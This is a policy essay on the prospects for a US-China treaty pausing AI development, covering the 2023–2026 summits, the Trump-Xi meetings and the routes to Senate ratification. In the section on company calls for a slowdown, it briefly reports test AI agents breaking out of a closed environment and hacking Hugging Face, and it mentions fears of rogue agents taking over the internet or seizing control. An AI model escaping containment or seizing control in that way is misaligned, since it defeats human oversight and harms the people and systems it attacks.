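When the most powerful states accepted a limit, something outside the negotiations had usually changed first. The Cuban missile crisis came before the partial test ban, and Gorbachev's change of policy came before the treaty on armies in Europe. The ozone talks went from a convention without limits to a binding protocol in two and a half years, and scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole during that time. Covid-19 was a bigger shock than any of these, but governments didn't agree on how to respond to it.

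Earlier talks then helped governments act quickly. In 1963 the negotiators already had a draft, and they knew from years of failure that neither side would yield on inspections. This benefit is narrower than supporters of immediate negotiations often claim, but it could matter a great deal for AI, because if a frightening accident persuaded Washington and Beijing to stop, they might have only months to agree on how.

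The voting rules also made a difference. Talks that allowed majority voting produced the landmine treaty in a little over a year, but a treaty adopted this way binds only the states that agree to join. The United States and China could each block an AI pause in practice under any voting rules, so majority voting could help settle only the terms for other countries.

The test-ban negotiators were also lucky that they could leave underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. The public feared tests in the atmosphere, which foreign instruments could detect, so banning those satisfied much of the demand without inspections. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on the largest training runs, which need data centres that satellites can find. That limit would leave out research on better algorithms. The superpowers continued their arms race underground for decades without disaster, but if supporters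 of a pause are right, AI companies that continued their race through research could still build superintelligence.

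## Would the United States and China sign?

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a limit on large training runs, although AI came up at all three meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Over the previous three years, both governments had signed some declarations about AI at international summits and declined to sign others.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

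Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on research and to meet again, but accepted no limits on AI.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including China's Zhipu, made the firmest promise of the series. They said they would publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model they couldn't keep below it. But each company set its own level, and nobody could penalise a company that ignored it. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed a statement agreeing to work on their own thresholds for the following summit. China attended but did not sign.

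Governments arrived in Paris in February 2025 without those thresholds. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States, China and more than eighty other countries endorsed a declaration, but it was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the meeting that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while attention to catastrophic risk shrank.

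The United Nations has two newer bodies, a scientific panel of forty experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military AI, but the United States still voted against appointing its members. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty requires parties to protect human rights and democracy when they use AI, but it does not limit how capable their models can be, and it exempts national defence. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

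### The companies ask to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He feared that a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

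The executives asked to slow AI development, not pause it. In Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a former US Treasury official explains that many people in the industry think any technology that can be invented will be, so an indefinite pause seems impractical to them. Anthropic and OpenAI also face a prisoners' dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Altman and Amodei did promise to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access.

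Amodei's essay proposed several agreements that the United States might seek with China and other authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists them in order of difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei argued that a country would lose little of its strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." That makes a speed limit easier to accept than a pause, but inspectors would have to measure the pace of a rival's research, and research is the hardest part of AI to check.

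President Trump was unmoved, telling reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). At the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Others there pressed for one. The UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing". Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council the next day. This account of the UN events comes from a statement by Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute and wanted every country to halt work on self-improving AI immediately.

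Also on 23 September, Senator Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The United States would need a law like this to carry out a treaty. But on its own the law would bind only people and companies under American jurisdiction, and Trump could veto the bill.

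### What the summits produced

Xi arrived in Washington that same day for a three-day state visit, and afterwards each government published a list of what they had agreed. The list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. The two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

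The White House published nearly the same words as China, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. But the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name doesn't mean the two governments are discussing superintelligence in the usual sense. The White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, although China's list has only "AI".

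Neither list explains how the channel would work. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

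In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on AI for the American side, said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports. Trump then told NBC that both sides thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" on AI, but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that on the same day he said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it.

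Bessent announced the most specific result the next day, also on television. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but a moment later he described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations. The narrower version might cover little more than starting a war, which no government is known to have handed over to a machine, whereas the broader one would also cover a drone choosing a target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Biden and Xi made a more limited promise in November 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

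| Result | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Both governments' written lists | Any aim beyond exchanging views |
| Incident channel (September) | Both governments' written lists | What counts as an incident, and any duty to report one |
| Sharing test methods (November) | A speech by Bessent | A published agreement |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | A television interview with Trump | A definition |
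| Humans in military decisions (November) | A television interview with Bessent | A text, and which decisions it covers |
| A limit on developing AI | Nowhere | Everything |

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips again. The new rules also restrict Chinese companies that rent computing power in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent defended the restrictions on their merits and didn't offer to relax them, so the United States may not have imposed them as something to trade away later. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that the leaders held hands and briefly hugged but left the dispute over chips unresolved.

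### What Washington would give up

American officials believe their country is ahead, and a pause would stop it from extending its lead. Bessent calls that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says hackers are already using in cyberattacks. He also thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". A government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to agree to a pause, much as American officials who trusted their nuclear monopoly saw little need for the Baruch Plan.

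A pause would be expensive too. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5 per cent of American economic output in 2027, and AI shares fell after the September calls, which were only for a slower pace. Anton Leicht adds in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States doesn't need a treaty to regulate AI at home and wants little from other countries on AI. That is true of most harms from AI, such as fraud or job losses, but less true of superintelligence, because American law can't stop a Chinese company from building it.

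The main reason for the United States to sign is that an AI catastrophe would harm Americans wherever it began. A pause could also appeal to officials if they came to think that the American lead over China was about to disappear, because a treaty could preserve it. A treaty would also let American companies that wanted to slow down do so without losing ground to Chinese ones. Amodei gave the danger of losing ground as a reason for including China in any slowdown.

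### What Beijing would give up

A pause would require China to accept second place, perhaps for decades, and Chinese commentators suspect that this is its purpose. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, argues that the American companies want to turn a temporary lead into permanent rules. It notes that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and that the company had contracted for enormous amounts of computing power. It also quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI official, who called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules that protect it from competitors.

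The timing and the contracts don't show that Amodei was insincere, since a company that feared both the technology and its rivals might buy chips while asking everyone to slow down. But the American proposals give China grounds for suspicion. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and supported keeping advanced chips from China, and Anthropic's policy chief asked the government to block their sale. In effect, people who wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips were also asking it to limit itself. China's foreign ministry replied on 14 September that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would only hinder the governance of AI.

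China also has a growing business to protect. Its companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, and by spring 2026 those models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, according to Global Times. A treaty that stopped companies from publishing better models would take away much of the appeal of Chinese AI. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Those partners might see a pause as an agreement between two rich powers to keep the best technology from them.

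Yet Chinese leaders have been more willing than Trump to talk about restraint. At the White House Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. In September 2024 a Chinese government standards committee had published a safety framework that listed the risk that future AI could copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. China's ruling party tolerates no rival centre of power, so it has its own reasons to dislike that prospect.

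Such statements don't show that China would sign a pause. Nobody opposes the goal of human control, and a government gives up nothing by endorsing it. Xi may also enjoy appearing more responsible than the American president. In the same talks he said that the two countries should not "guard against each other", which sounds like a complaint about export controls. Better access to chips might therefore make a pause more attractive to China.

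### When both sides expect to win

Each government seems to think its position will improve with time. Bessent says China's chips are years behind. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Political scientists call this mutual optimism and use it to explain why countries sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off. It can prevent a pause in the same way.

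Suppose a safe agreement to share the benefits of AI would be worth 100 in total. If the two countries race instead, the winner takes all 100, unless the race ends in catastrophe and both get nothing. Suppose also that the United States thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and China thinks it has a 50 per cent chance. They can't both be right, because the chances add up to 120 per cent.

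| Risk of catastrophe that both expect from a race | United States expects | China expects | Total needed to satisfy both | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 63 | 45 | 108 | No |
| 20 per cent | 56 | 40 | 96 | Yes |

At a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, no division of the 100 would give each country as much as it expects from racing. At 20 per cent, the United States could take 58 and China 42, and both would prefer that to a race. A deal becomes possible when the risk exceeds about 17 per cent. If the two governments agreed on their chances of winning, so that these added up to 100 per cent, any risk of catastrophe would make a deal possible.

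The dialogue sets no limits, but there is reason not to dismiss it. If officials actually compare how they test advanced models, they may form similar views of the danger and of who is ahead. However, each side has an incentive to exaggerate its progress, and with better information, the leading country could also find that it is further ahead than it thought.

### Sixty-seven senators

Even if Trump and Xi agreed on a pause, they would face different procedures at home. China's legislature approves important treaties, but the Communist Party controls it, so Xi's decision would be close to final. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 take part.

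A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, which is hard to get. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. In 2012 it voted 61 to 38 in favour of a convention on the rights of disabled people, but the convention failed because that was less than two-thirds. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate by the same vote in 1993 because President Clinton had submitted it as a congressional-executive agreement, which needs only a majority in each house.

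| Route | What Congress must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting consent | New START (71–26) |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses pass it by majority | The SALT I missile freeze |
| Executive agreement | Nothing, if the president already has the legal power | The Paris Agreement |
| Political commitment | Nothing | The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran |

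A congressional-executive agreement looks like the most practical of these for an AI pause. It would still usually need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, but Congress could pass the rules for American companies in the same law. An executive agreement would be quicker, but without an act of Congress, a president probably couldn't use one to forbid private companies from training models. A 1961 law also prevents presidents from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way unless the Senate or Congress approves. Lawyers would argue about whether AI chips or models count as armaments.

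China might prefer a treaty because it would show that both American parties supported the deal. But a treaty would not make the deal permanent, since presidents withdrew from the 1972 and 1987 missile treaties without asking the Senate again.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January. They can hold hearings, pay for research on verification and enact bills like Sanders's, if Trump will sign them. But only the president can open negotiations, and a treaty would still need Republican votes in the Senate. The Future of Life Institute responded to the Senate results with a statement titled *The pro-human movement is winning*. That may be right about American regulation, but Trump decides whether to negotiate with Xi, and his term lasts until January 2029.

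If Trump changed his mind, he might find ratification easier than a Democratic president would, because Republican senators have been more willing to trust an arms agreement when a Republican president negotiated it. The Senate approved President Reagan's missile treaty by 93 votes to 5, while only 13 Republicans voted for President Obama's New START.

American voters would probably not oppose a treaty. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 adults from October 2025, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that policy, and people answering a poll don't have to consider how a pause would affect their pensions or the balance of power with China. Public concern has grown since then, according to ABC News. Chinese citizens seem less worried. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per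 cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Xi therefore faces less public pressure to slow down, though he could also ignore it more easily.

### Out of reach, or closer than it was?

Leicht argues that a preventive treaty will probably never happen, because neither power has enough reason to want one and checking compliance would expose secrets that both guard closely. Governments also disagree about how important AI is, and they keep changing their minds. Negotiators who begin with deepfakes and copyright may have to start again a year later because their leaders now care only about military power. Leicht cites the European Union's AI Act, which began as a technical law on product safety and nearly failed once heads of government took an interest. He expects countries to act only after something has gone wrong,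 through narrow deals that leaders strike in a hurry. He advises researchers to keep short, simple proposals ready for that moment.

In September, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The same month, CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported one expert's view that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

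Some of Leicht's argument is out of date. His essay, evidently from 2025, describes governments that had barely noticed AI. A year later the two presidents were discussing it in person, and the heads of the leading American companies had asked for a slower pace. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, but by November he was calling minimum guardrails a good idea. After the May summit, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thought the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI were promising. The incident channel also resembles an early step in the staged route that Scher and colleagues describe.

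But neither government has publicly offered to take the other early steps on that route, such as giving notice of large training runs. Their agreement so far looks much more like one of the narrow, transactional deals that Leicht predicted than the beginning of a pause. It followed an alarming incident and a public outcry, and it required neither side to give anything up.

A pact is therefore closer than it was in February 2025, when the American vice-president mocked the subject, but it is still a long way off. The evidence from 2026 suggests that neither government would sign a pause now. Trump doesn't want one, and Xi hasn't said anything to suggest he would accept one that kept China behind.

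The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue. They could also agree on what counts as an AI incident. That would be a modest result, but it would require the two governments to agree on what a dangerous event looks like, which a pause treaty would also require.
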